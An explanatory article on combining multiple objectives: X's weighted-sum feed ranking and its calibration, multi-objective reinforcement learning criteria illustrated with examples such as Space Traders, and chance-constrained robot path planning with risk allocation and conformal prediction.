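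Weights with opposite signs also change the effect of error correlation. In the courier example both weights were positive, so errors in the same direction added up. On X, if Phoenix overestimates how active a viewer is, it may overestimate both replies and reports, and the two errors partly cancel. Errors do more harm when Phoenix overestimates replies to a heated post and underestimates reports. If the true probabilities of a reply and a report are 0.01 and 0.0003, and the predictions are 0.014 and 0.0001, the errors raise the post's score by 0.020 and 0.047.

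### Correcting the predictions

Ranking models often produce probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. One cause is the way engineers select training data. Most views lead to no reaction, so to save computing time, engineers may train the model on all the views that led to a report but only a tenth of those that didn't. The model then predicts a probability of about 0.003 when the true probability is 0.0003. That would make the report term −0.70 and push almost any post to the bottom. Engineers can correct this distortion exactly by multiplying the predicted odds by 0.1. Other causes are harder to correct, such as training data that covers only posts shown by an earlier version of the ranker, or changes in people's habits after training ends.

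A common test of ranking models can miss errors in the size of their predictions. It measures how often the model gives a post that got a reaction a higher probability than one that didn't, so the result stays the same if every prediction is ten times too high. That error wouldn't change the order of posts in a feed ranked by a single reaction, but in a weighted sum it gives that reaction ten times its intended influence.

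A standard repair is to correct each reaction's raw predictions with a monotone function, which makes them better calibrated without reversing the order of any two predictions. Isotonic regression learns this function from data. For reports, the engineer takes views that the model didn't train on and labels each one 1 if it led to a report and 0 if it didn't. The method then finds the non-decreasing function of the raw prediction with the smallest total squared difference from these labels.

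The calculation is simple. Sort the views into groups by raw prediction and find the report rate in each group. Wherever a group has a lower rate than the group before it, merge the two and use their combined rate. Repeat until the rates never fall. Here is an invented example with 100,000 views in each group:

| Raw prediction | Reports | Observed rate | Corrected probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
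| 0.00005 | 12 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 |
| 0.0001 | 33 | 0.00033 | 0.00030 |
| 0.0002 | 27 | 0.00027 | 0.00030 |
| 0.0005 | 80 | 0.00080 | 0.00080 |

The second and third groups are in the wrong order, though a difference between 33 and 27 reports could easily be chance. Merging them gives 60 reports in 200,000 views, a rate of 0.0003 per view. The post with a raw prediction of 0.0001 therefore gets a corrected probability of 0.0003, and its score returns from 0.0766 to 0.0298.

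The correction is itself uncertain, because a rate estimated from only 60 reports has a standard error of about 13%, or 0.009 in the score. Predictions of likes would have a much smaller margin of error with the same number of views.

A more serious limitation is that the correction is right only on average for posts with the same raw prediction. Suppose half of the posts with a corrected probability of 0.0003 are political arguments with a true rate of 0.0005, and the other half are holiday photos with a true rate of 0.0001. The report predictor is perfectly calibrated, but the combined score is 0.047 too high for every argument and 0.047 too low for every photo. If the arguments also have higher predicted reply rates, they will tend to fill the top of the feed. Cross-calibration is meant to detect this failure. Engineers can reduce it by fitting a separate correction for each type of post,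 but each correction then has fewer reports to learn from.

Engineers could instead compensate by changing the weights. If every report prediction is ten times too high, dividing the weight by ten gives the same ranking as correcting the predictions. But the weight then suits only that version of the model. If retraining shifts the predictions, the effective importance of a report changes even though its weight stays the same. In X's May documentation, predictions go from Phoenix to the weighted sum without a correction step, so X's weights may depend on the model in this way.

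### Whether the sum measures value

Even if X predicted a viewer's reactions perfectly, a high score would not necessarily mean that a post is good for the viewer. Replies are the clearest example.

Suppose one post has a 0.30 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. A second post, from a stranger, annoys the viewer, who has a 0.01 chance of liking it but a 0.06 chance of replying to argue. If both have a 0.0003 chance of a report, the first scores 0.130 and the second 0.235. Multiplying the second score by 0.75 because the post is from a stranger lowers it to 0.176, which is still higher than the first.

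There is evidence that people use replies this way. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X who reported their personal values and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. Posts from the accounts they followed generally matched their values, while the For You feed tended to promote posts that didn't. Likes and reposts also matched the users' values, but replies often went to posts that conflicted with them, according to NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs*. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, so a large weight on them gives a small share of behaviour a lot of influence.

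The study was observational, as Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X* notes, so it can't prove that the reply weight caused the mismatch. The data also come from September and October 2024, before the current weights took effect. A mismatch with someone's values isn't always bad for them, since some people want to read views they disagree with.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that angry replies had been causing people to see more ragebait, and that X had responded by giving the reply predictor a "15x boost" on friends' posts. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes his claim that this had greatly reduced such content. The code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making it four times as large, and does so only for original posts whose author and viewer follow each other.

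The post in the earlier worked example scored 0.0298. If a friend wrote it, the change makes its reply term 20 × 0.01 and raises its score to 0.180, just above the 0.176 for the stranger's annoying post. The annoying post's score hasn't changed, so it will still outscore most other posts from strangers. The larger weight also applies to a friend's post that starts an argument.

A field experiment published in *Science* in 2025 gives stronger evidence about the effects of ranking, because the researchers changed the feeds themselves. They recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign and installed a browser extension that reordered their For You feeds, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents, and one group saw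 fewer of these posts while another saw more.

People who saw fewer of the hostile posts felt less negative towards the opposing party, and those who saw more felt more negative. The change was about as large as what normally happens in the United States over three years. The group with less hostile feeds also spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes, so a ranking system that maximized time and likes would not have produced the calmer feed.

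This shows that more engagement can come with a worse result on another measure. It doesn't show that viewers preferred the calmer feed, because hostility towards a political party harms society at least as much as it harms the person who feels it. The researchers also didn't vary X's weights, so the experiment can't show which weights would be better.

Predicting reactions more accurately won't solve this problem. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a model that would better predict how long people view a post. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that a heated argument can hold someone's attention as well as a useful explanation can.

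A weighted sum doesn't have to be limited to engagement, because its designers can add any objective they can predict. The language model in the *Science* experiment could supply a hostility score with a negative weight. Platforms can also survey users, as Meta does between short videos on Facebook, and use the answers in their recommendations. According to Social Media Today's *Meta's Outlines How It's Improved Its Reels Recommendations*, Meta reports that the match between its recommendations and users' true interests rose from 48.3% to over 70%. If the surveys also define "true interests", this mainly shows that the system got better at predicting survey answers. An answer given right after a video may also differ from what the person would say a month later. KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by a group of experts on recommender systems, calls on platforms to optimize for long-term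 value to users, and to publish their weights and the metrics they use to measure that value.

Survey answers could also help set the existing weights. An analyst could find the weights for likes, replies and reports that best predict whether people say a post was worth seeing. If replies added nothing to the prediction once likes were taken into account, their weight would fall to about zero. The analyst would have to refit the weights regularly, because people change what they post in response to them. In August, Foreground Digital was advising its readers to write posts that people will forward. By December, X had a label for posts written to attract replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies to these posts don't count towards their ranking, although Mick could not confirm that this rule was active.

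Far fewer people answer surveys than like posts, so the survey predictor has less data to learn from. If the survey term has enough weight to change the feed, that weight will also magnify the predictor's errors.

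## An agent with two goals: combining before or after taking the average

X applies its weights to predicted averages. Because its rule is a weighted sum, it would get the same scores by applying the weights to what each viewer did and then averaging. With most other rules, the order of weighting and averaging changes the result.

This difference matters in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A program with several objectives receives a vector of rewards at each step, one number per objective, and its return R is the total of these vectors over a run. It needs a combination rule f to compare policies, which are ways of choosing an action in every situation. Researchers use two criteria:

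- **Scalarised expected returns:** average the returns first, then combine the averages. A policy's value is f(E[R]).
- **Expected scalarised returns:** combine the returns of each run first, then average the results. A policy's value is E[f(R)].

In the courier's choice, if each objective counts 1 when met and 0 when missed, and f multiplies these values, the first criterion gives the product of the probabilities of meeting each objective. The second gives the probability of meeting both.

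### A gamble and a sure thing

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which the order of combining and averaging changes which action ranks higher. The agent can gamble, which gives (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, or play safe, which always gives (1, 1). The two objectives are combined by multiplying them. If the agent averages first, the gamble becomes (1.5, 1.5) and scores 2.25, while playing safe scores 1. If it multiplies first, the gamble scores 0 in both outcomes, so playing safe ranks higher. In the original example the rewards repeat at every later step, but that doesn't change either ranking.

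| Action | Average return | Combine the averages | Average the combined results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 | 0 |
| Safe | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The gamble has the better averages, but every single run scores zero on one objective, so the product is always zero.

For any two quantities X and Y:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The last term is the covariance, the average product of X's and Y's deviations from their means. In the gamble, one objective is always 1.5 above its mean when the other is 1.5 below, so the covariance is −2.25 and cancels the 2.25 exactly. When the rule multiplies, the two criteria therefore differ only by the covariance, which measures how the outcomes are correlated. In the intensive care records described earlier, the covariance is the gap of about 1.2 percentage points between the true joint rate and the product of the two rates.

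A weighted sum has no product term, so by linearity of expectation the two criteria always agree.

Combining before averaging and combining after can disagree even when correlation plays no role. The rule log X + log Y ranks outcomes known with certainty exactly as the product does, but its average doesn't depend on how X and Y are correlated. The two criteria still disagree because the average of log X is lower than the log of the average of X whenever X varies.

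### One run or many

Suppose someone takes the gamble n times and cares about the product of their two average scores. The expected product is 2.25 − 2.25/n, because the covariance of two averages over n independent runs is 1/n of the covariance for a single run. This is 0 for one run, 1.125 for two (already better than the safe action) and 2.025 for ten. Expected scalarised returns corresponds to one run, and scalarised expected returns is the limit as n grows.

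This supports the advice of Roijers and colleagues, who recommend averaging first when the same user runs the policy many times and the returns accumulate. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that processes videos all day. The company cares about average power use and average delay, so one slow job hardly matters. But a patient who will have a treatment only once cares about that single result. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2025) adds rescue robots, government budgets and climate policy as cases where nobody can average out a bad result by trying again.

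Averaging first can also lead to treating people inconsistently. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) compares three actions under the log rule. Returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) reproduce the paper's figures. Combining within each run favours (4, 4), because its product is 16 and the others' is 9. Combining the averages favours a coin toss between the other two actions, because their average is (5, 5), with a product of 25. No weighted sum with positive weights picks (4, 4).

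If the two numbers are symptom relief and freedom from side effects, the coin toss gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next patient almost no relief. Roijers and colleagues object to mixing drug treatments in this way because individual patients are badly off even though the averages look excellent.

However, some goals only make sense for averages. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that expected scalarised returns can't express every preference about how outcomes are distributed. Suppose a food bank makes one delivery a day to one of two equally needy villages. Each day's result is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and a rule that treats the villages alike must value both results equally. The average of its daily scores is then the same even if one village gets every delivery. Multiplying the villages' average shares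 instead gives 0.25 for an even split and 0 if one village gets every delivery.

### Space Traders

It is harder to find the best policy when the rule applies to averages. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, demonstrated this with a tiny problem called Space Traders. A ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. It chooses one of three routes on each leg:

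| Route | Chance of surviving either leg | Time from A to B | Time from B to A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect | 1.00 | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 0.90 | 6, or 1 if it fails | 8, or 7 if it fails |
| Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The agent must complete at least 88% of its trips and, subject to that, minimise its average time. The 88% requirement applies to an average, so the criterion is scalarised expected returns. Only three of the nine fixed policies meet the requirement. Going indirectly both ways always succeeds and takes 22 units of time. Going out indirectly and returning directly succeeds 90% of the time and takes 19.9 units. Going out directly and returning indirectly also succeeds 90% of the time but takes only 14.5 units, so it is the best of the three.

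Maximizing a weighted sum can't produce this policy. Suppose each failure counts as a fixed amount of time. If that amount is below 90, a policy that teleports out has the best total, and if it is above 90, going indirectly both ways does.

The baseline method, multi-objective Q-learning, estimates the average future return on each objective for every action in every situation, then applies the threshold rule to those estimates at each step. In 20 training runs of 20,000 trips each, it found the best policy once. Thirteen runs ended with the slower 90% policy, and two ended with a policy that succeeds 85% of the time.

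The agent goes wrong because it chooses its route home using only what it knows at planet B. It earns the success reward at the end of the trip, so its success total at B is zero whichever way it came. From B, the direct route is faster than the indirect one and succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the 88% threshold. The agent therefore always returns directly, so only the indirect route out keeps its overall success rate above the threshold.

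But the 88% requirement also covers trips that fail before reaching B. An agent that goes out directly has already used 10 of its 12 percentage points of permitted failure, so it should return by the safe route. It needs information about trips that never reached B to work this out.

Ding and colleagues tried three remedies:

1. They gave the agent a reward of −1 as soon as a trip failed, and adjusted the threshold to match. The agent's records at B then included the risk it had taken on the way. This worked until they added an extra stop on the direct route, which delayed the penalty. The agent then never found the best policy.
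2. They had the agent track how often it reached each planet and its average returns on trips that did and didn't get there. This worked on the original problem. In a variant with the times of the two legs swapped, it kept choosing the old policy, because failures during its own exploratory moves made the safe route to B look risky.
3. They made the agent choose one of the nine complete policies before leaving. This worked on every variant, but the number of policies grows exponentially. Three routes at each of ten planets would give 59,049.

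An earlier version with the same title (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for the original problem. The learning rate sets how far each new result moves the estimates.

| Method | Best policy found, constant learning rate | Best policy found, decaying learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Immediate penalty for failure | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Statistics on all trips | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
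| Choosing a whole policy | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With a decaying learning rate, the baseline chose the slower 90% policy all 20 times. The decay improved its estimates, which made its choices more consistent, but better estimates couldn't fix its flawed method of choosing.

The researchers considered only policies without randomness, because some applications don't allow it. A random policy would be faster here. If the ship teleports out and returns indirectly on 80% of trips, and goes indirectly both ways on the other 20%, it succeeds 88% of the time and takes 11.2 units of time on average.

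### Thresholds and noisy estimates

The last row of the table shows the effect of noise alone. An agent that chooses among whole policies has no trouble with local choices, but it failed in 6 of 20 runs when the learning rate stayed constant.

A constant rate of 0.01 moves an estimate 1% of the way towards each new result, so the estimate never settles. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time is 0.02 above the threshold of 0.88, and a rough calculation gives its estimate a typical error of the same size. A policy that succeeds 85% of the time is 0.03 below the threshold, and its estimate has a typical error of about 0.025. The estimate for the best policy will therefore often fall below the threshold, and the estimate for a worse one will sometimes rise above it. In one run, a lucky streak pushed the estimate for going directly both ways above 0.88, although its true success rate is 0.81.

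With a weighted sum, a small error can only cause a small loss. If an error of 0.01 in an action's value changes the choice, the two actions were within 0.01 of each other. This no longer holds when the value depends on a threshold. Ding and colleagues give an example in which the first objective must exceed a threshold, and missing it subtracts 100 points. (The paper prints the threshold as 0.88, but the numbers only work with 8.8.) One action has true values of (10, 5) and is worth 5. The other has (8.5, 6), misses the threshold and is worth −94. If the agent overestimates the 8.5 by 0.5, it values the second action at 6 and picks it, which loses 99 points compared with the first action.

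Smooth rules avoid the sudden jump, but noise can still bias their results. If an agent estimates both averages in the gamble from the same n runs and multiplies them, its estimate of the true value, 2.25, will be too low by 2.25/n on average. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this kind of bias as the reason earlier learning methods needed so much data. The paper's method combines estimates from small and large batches to remove the need for extra data, so halving the permitted error takes about four times as much data, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

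### Several timescales at once

An agent can also apply a rule for combining the objectives at each step of a run, add up the results, and maximise the average total. Mertens and colleagues call this returns of scalarised rewards. It suits harms that happen immediately, such as a car crash, where many gentle bumps do less harm than one violent impact.

In one example, a company assigns three workers to three tasks involving a toxic substance, and each worker's dose is a separate objective. A dose becomes harmful at around 25 units in a day or 400 in a month. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker absorbs about 17.5 units a day, the second most skilled about 28, and the least skilled about 56.

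If the most skilled worker always does that task, everyone stays below 25 a day, but that worker absorbs about 525 in a month. Sharing the task reduces the monthly total but exposes the others to more than 25 on some days. The three criteria led to different schedules:

- Scoring each day kept the workers on their usual tasks.
- Scoring each month rotated them, with totals near 400 and some days over the daily limit.
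- Scoring the long-run average rotated the two most skilled workers and let the third go over the limit.

Mertens and colleagues then multiplied the daily, monthly and long-run scores together, hoping to satisfy all three. The resulting schedule gave the least skilled worker the most toxic task even more often. Multiplication didn't protect that worker because each score was itself a sum over workers, so two safe workers could offset one in danger. The scores also barely changed with extra exposure once a worker was well past the limit.

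The paper presents this as an illustration. Each method was trained only three times, with a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so the algorithms may explain some of the differences. But the arithmetic alone shows that a schedule can meet the daily limit and still break the monthly one.

The formula G(E[F(R)]), from Kim and colleagues, covers two of these timescales. F scores each complete run, and G combines the average scores. The formula reduces to scalarised expected returns if F leaves the returns unchanged, and to expected scalarised returns if G is a plain sum. A hospital could use F to penalise bad outcomes for individual patients and G to keep average results fair between groups.

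### Learning the whole distribution

An agent that stores only averages can't calculate expected scalarised returns for a curved rule. For the gamble, it would store (1.5, 1.5), a result that never happens. If it stored a separate distribution for each objective, it would know that each score is 0 or 3 with equal probability, but it would also need to know which scores occur together.

Chouaki and colleagues' method learns this joint distribution. For each action, a neural network assigns probabilities to a grid of possible future returns. The agent adds the rewards it has already received to each point on the grid, applies the combination rule, and averages the results, weighted by their probabilities.

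The rewards an agent has already received can change its best choice. Suppose the agent has (2, 0) and can add (9, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 9). The products of the resulting totals are 11, 24 and 27, so it should choose (1, 9). If it had started with (0, 0), (4, 4) would have been best.

In tests on standard problems, the method needed less experience than existing algorithms to match their policies. It can also train policies for several combination rules from the same experience, which helps when users aren't sure what they want. The main drawback is the size of the grid. With 50 possible values per objective, two objectives need 2,500 points and four need 6.25 million. The designer must also know the range of possible returns in advance.

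### Concave rules for AI safety

Some AI safety researchers want agents to avoid serious harm on any objective, even if that means giving up large gains on others. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) proposes concave rules, under which each additional unit of an objective adds less value than the one before. The forum post *All About Concave and Convex Agents* equates concavity with risk aversion, because a concave agent prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average.

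Their main rule transforms each objective's score x and adds up the results:

- For gains, f(x) = ln(x + 1).
- For losses, f(x) = 1 − exp(−x).

An action that gains 3 on one objective and loses 1 on another has a plain sum of 2, but under this rule it scores 1.39 − 1.72 = −0.33, so the agent ranks it below doing nothing, which scores zero. Offsetting a loss of 1 takes a gain of about 4.6, and offsetting a loss of 2 takes a gain of about 594.

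An agent could instead maximise its worst score, but Smith and colleagues argue that with dozens of objectives it would usually do nothing, because almost every action makes something slightly worse. A threshold is more flexible, but someone has to set it in advance, and improvements beyond it don't count. A concave rule also avoids the sudden jump that made Space Traders so sensitive to noise.

The experimental support is modest. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) reports that an agent using the rule learned faster than one using a threshold method on a task of delivering bottles without leaving broken ones behind. The task is set in a small grid world and has two objectives, while the proposal is motivated by problems with dozens.

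One objection is that the rule depends on the units. If the designer divides both scores in the first example by ten, the action gains 0.3 and loses 0.1. It now scores +0.16, so the agent takes it. A weighted sum would keep the same preference after this change. Smith and colleagues recognise the problem and designed their experiments to test scores from a hundredth to a hundred times their original size. They leave open how to choose the right scale.

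A concave utility function also does little to restrain an agent with only one objective. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) points out that such an agent will keep maximising reward because more reward still raises its utility, however slowly. An agent with several objectives can instead switch its effort from one to another. For a single objective, the paper suggests a utility that falls once the agent has enough reward.

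The most serious objection is that the agent in these experiments applied the rule to its estimates of average future reward, so the rule penalised poor averages but not the risk within a run. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of losing 10 on a safety objective and otherwise has no effect. Its average loss is 1, which gives a penalty of 1.72. Applying the rule to each outcome and then averaging gives a penalty of about 2,200.

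Switching the order would make the agent averse to such risks, but perhaps far too averse. It would then need a guaranteed gain of about 8 on another objective to offset even a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10. A designer who applies the rule to outcomes would therefore need a much gentler penalty for losses, or the agent would go back to doing nothing.

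## Planning a robot's path: the probability that every constraint holds

A designer can limit the probability of harm instead of penalising harm. An underwater vehicle mapping the seabed gets more detailed data the closer it travels to the bottom, but a collision could destroy it. Its operator might accept a 5% chance of a collision during the mission and ask for the lowest path within that limit.

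*Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles* (Blackmore, Ono and Williams, 2011) describes this kind of problem for vehicles such as aircraft. A plan fails if the vehicle hits an obstacle or leaves the region its operator specified. The planner must find the most efficient path whose probability of failure is below a set limit.

A typical constraint is that the vehicle must be above the seabed at a particular time. Each constraint is an objective that the vehicle either meets or misses. A joint chance constraint limits the probability that the vehicle breaks at least one of them. A plan that exceeds this limit is unacceptable, however low its cost.

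### Why the total risk is hard to calculate

The predictor is a model of how the vehicle moves. It gives the planned position at each time step and a probability distribution for the error around it, usually Gaussian (bell-shaped).

For one flat boundary at one moment, the probability of crossing depends only on the distance to the boundary divided by the standard deviation of the error. A distance of 3.09 standard deviations gives a probability of 0.1%. The planner can also start from an acceptable risk and calculate the safety margin that produces it.

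The total risk is harder to compute because errors at different times are correlated. A current that pushes the vehicle down at one step usually leaves it too low at the next. The planner would have to integrate the joint probability distribution of the vehicle's positions at all steps. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) explains that this integral has no closed-form solution.

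Simulation can estimate the risk of one plan, but a planner has to compare a huge number of them. One method draws a fixed set of random disturbances and finds the best path that is safe for nearly all of them. With 100 samples and a 1% limit on failures, its paths failed 12.4% of the time, probably because the planner fits the path to those particular samples. The path can then pass very close to an obstacle as long as none of the sampled disturbances pushes the robot into it. More samples would help, but 300 took over an hour on a single problem, and 1,000 exceeded the computer's memory.

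### Dividing a risk budget

The usual solution avoids the joint probability altogether. Boole's inequality says that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities of failure. The sum can be too high because it counts a trip with two failures twice, but it can never be too low. (This is the lower Fréchet bound on joint success, written in terms of failures.)

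The planner can therefore treat the limit as a budget:

1. Divide the total permitted risk among the constraints.
2. Convert each constraint's share into a safety margin.
3. Find the cheapest planned path that stays outside all the margins.

The third step is an ordinary planning problem with no probabilities in it. If the separate risks are right, the resulting path meets the limit no matter how the failures are correlated.

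Suppose there are fifty constraints, each with a 0.1% risk. The bound on the total is 5%, but the true total depends on how the failures are related:

| Relationship between failures | Probability of at least one failure |
| --- | --- |
| No two ever happen on the same trip | 5% |
| Independent | 4.9% |
| All happen on the same trips | 0.1% |

In the last case, the planner could have allowed a 5% risk at every constraint without exceeding the limit. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 metres, the margin could have been 16.4 metres instead of 30.9.

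### Equal and unequal shares

The simplest way to divide the risk budget is equally, but unequal shares can give a faster path. For example, a racing driver who wants to limit the chance of hitting a wall can finish sooner by leaving a wide margin on the straights and a narrow one at the corners, where driving close to the wall saves the most time. Ono and Williams (2008) use this example in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* to introduce iterative risk allocation, which starts with equal shares and improves them.

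Suppose the underwater vehicle has fifty constraints, a total risk limit of 5% and a standard deviation of 10 metres throughout. Dividing the risk equally allows 0.1% for each constraint, which requires a margin of 30.9 metres. The path comes down to this margin at five points near the top of a ridge. At the other 45 points, the path is much higher than it needs to be because the vehicle can't dive steeply enough to follow the seabed. The actual risk at each of those points is only 0.001%.

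The algorithm takes back part of the unused risk at those 45 points. With one setting Ono and Williams tested, it takes back 70%, which lowers each share to 0.031% and frees about 3.1 percentage points. It divides these equally among the five points on the ridge, raising their shares to 0.72% and reducing their margins to 24.5 metres. Then it plans a new path and repeats the process, never letting the total exceed 5%. If the risk at the other points stays the same, the shares on the ridge approach 0.99% and the margins approach 23.3 metres.

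The cost can't rise from one round to the next, because the previous path is still allowed. However, the algorithm may stop before it reaches the best allocation. *Iterative Risk Allocation*, by Ono and Williams, compares the algorithm with a general-purpose method on 237 random problems. Iterative allocation had a slightly lower average cost and took 0.33 seconds instead of almost half a minute.

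Ono and colleagues measured how much optimising the shares reduced the effort needed to control the vehicle. They used 100 simulated problems, each with one randomly placed obstacle and a limit of 1%.

| Method | Average cost | Actual probability of failure | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 0.726 | 0.02% | 0.4 seconds |
| Optimised shares | 0.672 | 0.95% | 25 seconds |
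| Optimised shares, allowing for steering corrections | 0.666 | 0.96% | 55 seconds |
| 100 random samples | 0.635 | 12.4% | 42 seconds |

Optimising the shares cut the average cost by 7%, or by 8% when the planner also accounted for the vehicle correcting its course along the way. It lowered the cost in all 100 problems. The sampling method had a lower cost only because it exceeded the limit.

With optimised shares, the vehicle's failure rate was almost the full 1% budget, so Boole's inequality itself wasted very little. Equal shares used only a fiftieth of the budget because they allocated most of the risk to constraints that didn't need it. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) reports the same pattern, with actual risk far below the allocated risk under equal shares and close to it after iterative allocation.

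The improvement was much larger for the underwater vehicle, which Ono and Williams simulated with real seabed data from Monterey Bay. Its average altitude above the seabed fell from 99.3 to 55.2, with a failure rate of 3.7% against a limit of 5%. But the method they compared theirs with both spread the risk evenly and used a looser bound than Boole's, so spreading the risk unevenly accounts for only part of the improvement.

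Researchers still use Boole's inequality for this problem. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Marques Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) optimises the shares of risk together with how strongly the vehicle steers back towards its planned path. The two choices interact because stronger corrections reduce the spread of positions, and therefore the margin needed for a given risk. Earlier methods alternated between optimising each one, with no guarantee of reaching even a locally best combination. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg instead prepare a set of steering rules in advance, and the planner chooses among them while it divides the risk.

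### When the bound is close

Boole's inequality is exact when no two failures can happen on the same trip. If failures are independent and their probabilities add up to a limit of 1%, the true risk is at least 0.995%, so almost none of the allowed risk goes unused. If all N failures always happen together, the true risk is only 1/N of the limit.

Ono and colleagues argue that most practical problems are closer to the first case. A vehicle can't hit two separate obstacles at the same moment, and hitting an obstacle at one time step doesn't usually mean hitting it at others.

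The second part of that argument depends on the length of the time steps. If the planner checks the position every tenth of a second, a vehicle that has drifted into an obstacle will probably still be inside it at the next check. If each check has a 0.1% risk, going from fifty checks to a hundred over the same path raises the bound from 5% to 10%, although the actual danger is the same. The planner must then widen its margins to meet the same risk limit.

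Checking less often has the opposite problem, because the vehicle can hit something between checks. One path that Ono and colleagues plotted seems to cut across an obstacle for this reason. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) reports that, in tests, a planner that considers only separate time steps systematically broke its risk limits between those steps. The paper's alternative models the uncertainty continuously.

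### When the error distribution is wrong

Boole's inequality bounds the probability that any constraint fails, however the failures are correlated, but the bound can be wrong if the separate risks are wrong. In the simulations by Ono and colleagues, the disturbances came from the same Gaussian distribution that the planner assumed, so the simulations didn't test that assumption.

A small error in the assumed standard deviation can greatly increase the risk. Suppose the planner assumes a standard deviation of 10 metres and sets margins of 30.9 metres, but the true standard deviation is 12 metres. Each margin is then 2.58 standard deviations wide, so the risk at each constraint is 0.5% instead of 0.1%. With fifty constraints, the bound on the total risk is 25%. If the failures are independent, the true risk is about 22%, more than four times the 5% limit.

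Stricter limits make this worse. A margin meant to give a risk of 0.001% would really give 0.019%, which is 19 times as high.

The distribution can have the right standard deviation but the wrong shape. Suppose the standard deviation is 8 metres on nine missions out of ten, when the sea is calm, and 20.6 metres on the tenth, when currents are strong. The overall standard deviation is still 10 metres, but a margin of 30.9 metres now gives a risk of 0.67% at each constraint.

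The currents also make failures coincide, because each mission is either calm or rough throughout. If the errors are otherwise independent, the total risk is about 10%, well below the bound of 34% but still twice the limit. The planner would be wrong about both the separate risks and their correlation, and the second mistake would only partly offset the first.

Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) say in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* that assumptions like the Gaussian one rarely hold in practice. Their planner uses recorded trajectories to build a set of plausible distributions, then requires the path to be safe under the worst of them. It limits the risk at each time step separately, so an operator who wants to limit the risk of the whole trip would still have to combine those risks.

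### Calibrating the largest error

Conformal prediction is a way to set a margin from past errors without assuming a particular distribution. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, use it to get one guarantee for a whole trip:

1. Collect practice problems that played no part in building the model. Use the model to plan several paths for each, and run them on the real robot.
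2. For each problem, record the largest distance between the planned and actual positions at any time step on any of those paths.
3. Sort these distances. For a 90% guarantee with 100 practice problems, take the 91st smallest.
4. Use that distance as the margin around every obstacle and inside the edge of the goal area.

If a new problem comes from the same source as the practice problems, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101 when ranked together with theirs. So the probability that it is no larger than the 91st smallest of theirs is at least 91/101, or just over 90%. If the new problem's largest error fits within the margin, all its other errors do too.

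This replaces many constraints with one. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) states the general principle that a set of constraints holds exactly when the most violated one does. Nobody has to estimate the correlation between errors, because it already affects the size of the largest errors.

Conformal prediction can also set a separate margin for each time step, an approach described in *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which plans paths for a robot that balances on a ball. A guarantee for the whole path then needs Boole's inequality again, which makes the margins larger and requires much more data. If a 5% risk is divided equally among fifty steps, each step needs a 99.9% guarantee, which takes at least 999 recorded trajectories, whereas calibrating the largest error takes at least 19.

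Using the largest error gives every time step and coordinate the same margin. Errors usually grow along the path, so a margin wide enough for the end is wider than necessary at the start. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) scales the errors before taking the largest, so that the margin can vary with the time step and coordinate. Dividing a risk budget unequally has a similar purpose.

Natraj and colleagues tested their method on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) that had to fly past five obstacles to a goal. The planner used a neural network that had learned the drone's motion without random disturbances, but the simulated drone was subject to them. The researchers calibrated the margin on 100 problems and tested it on another 100.

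When the planner treated the network's output as exact, the drone completed about 55% of its tasks. With a calibrated margin, it completed about 80% when the target was 30% and 100% when the target was 90%. The results exceeded the targets partly because a drone can stray outside its margin without hitting anything.

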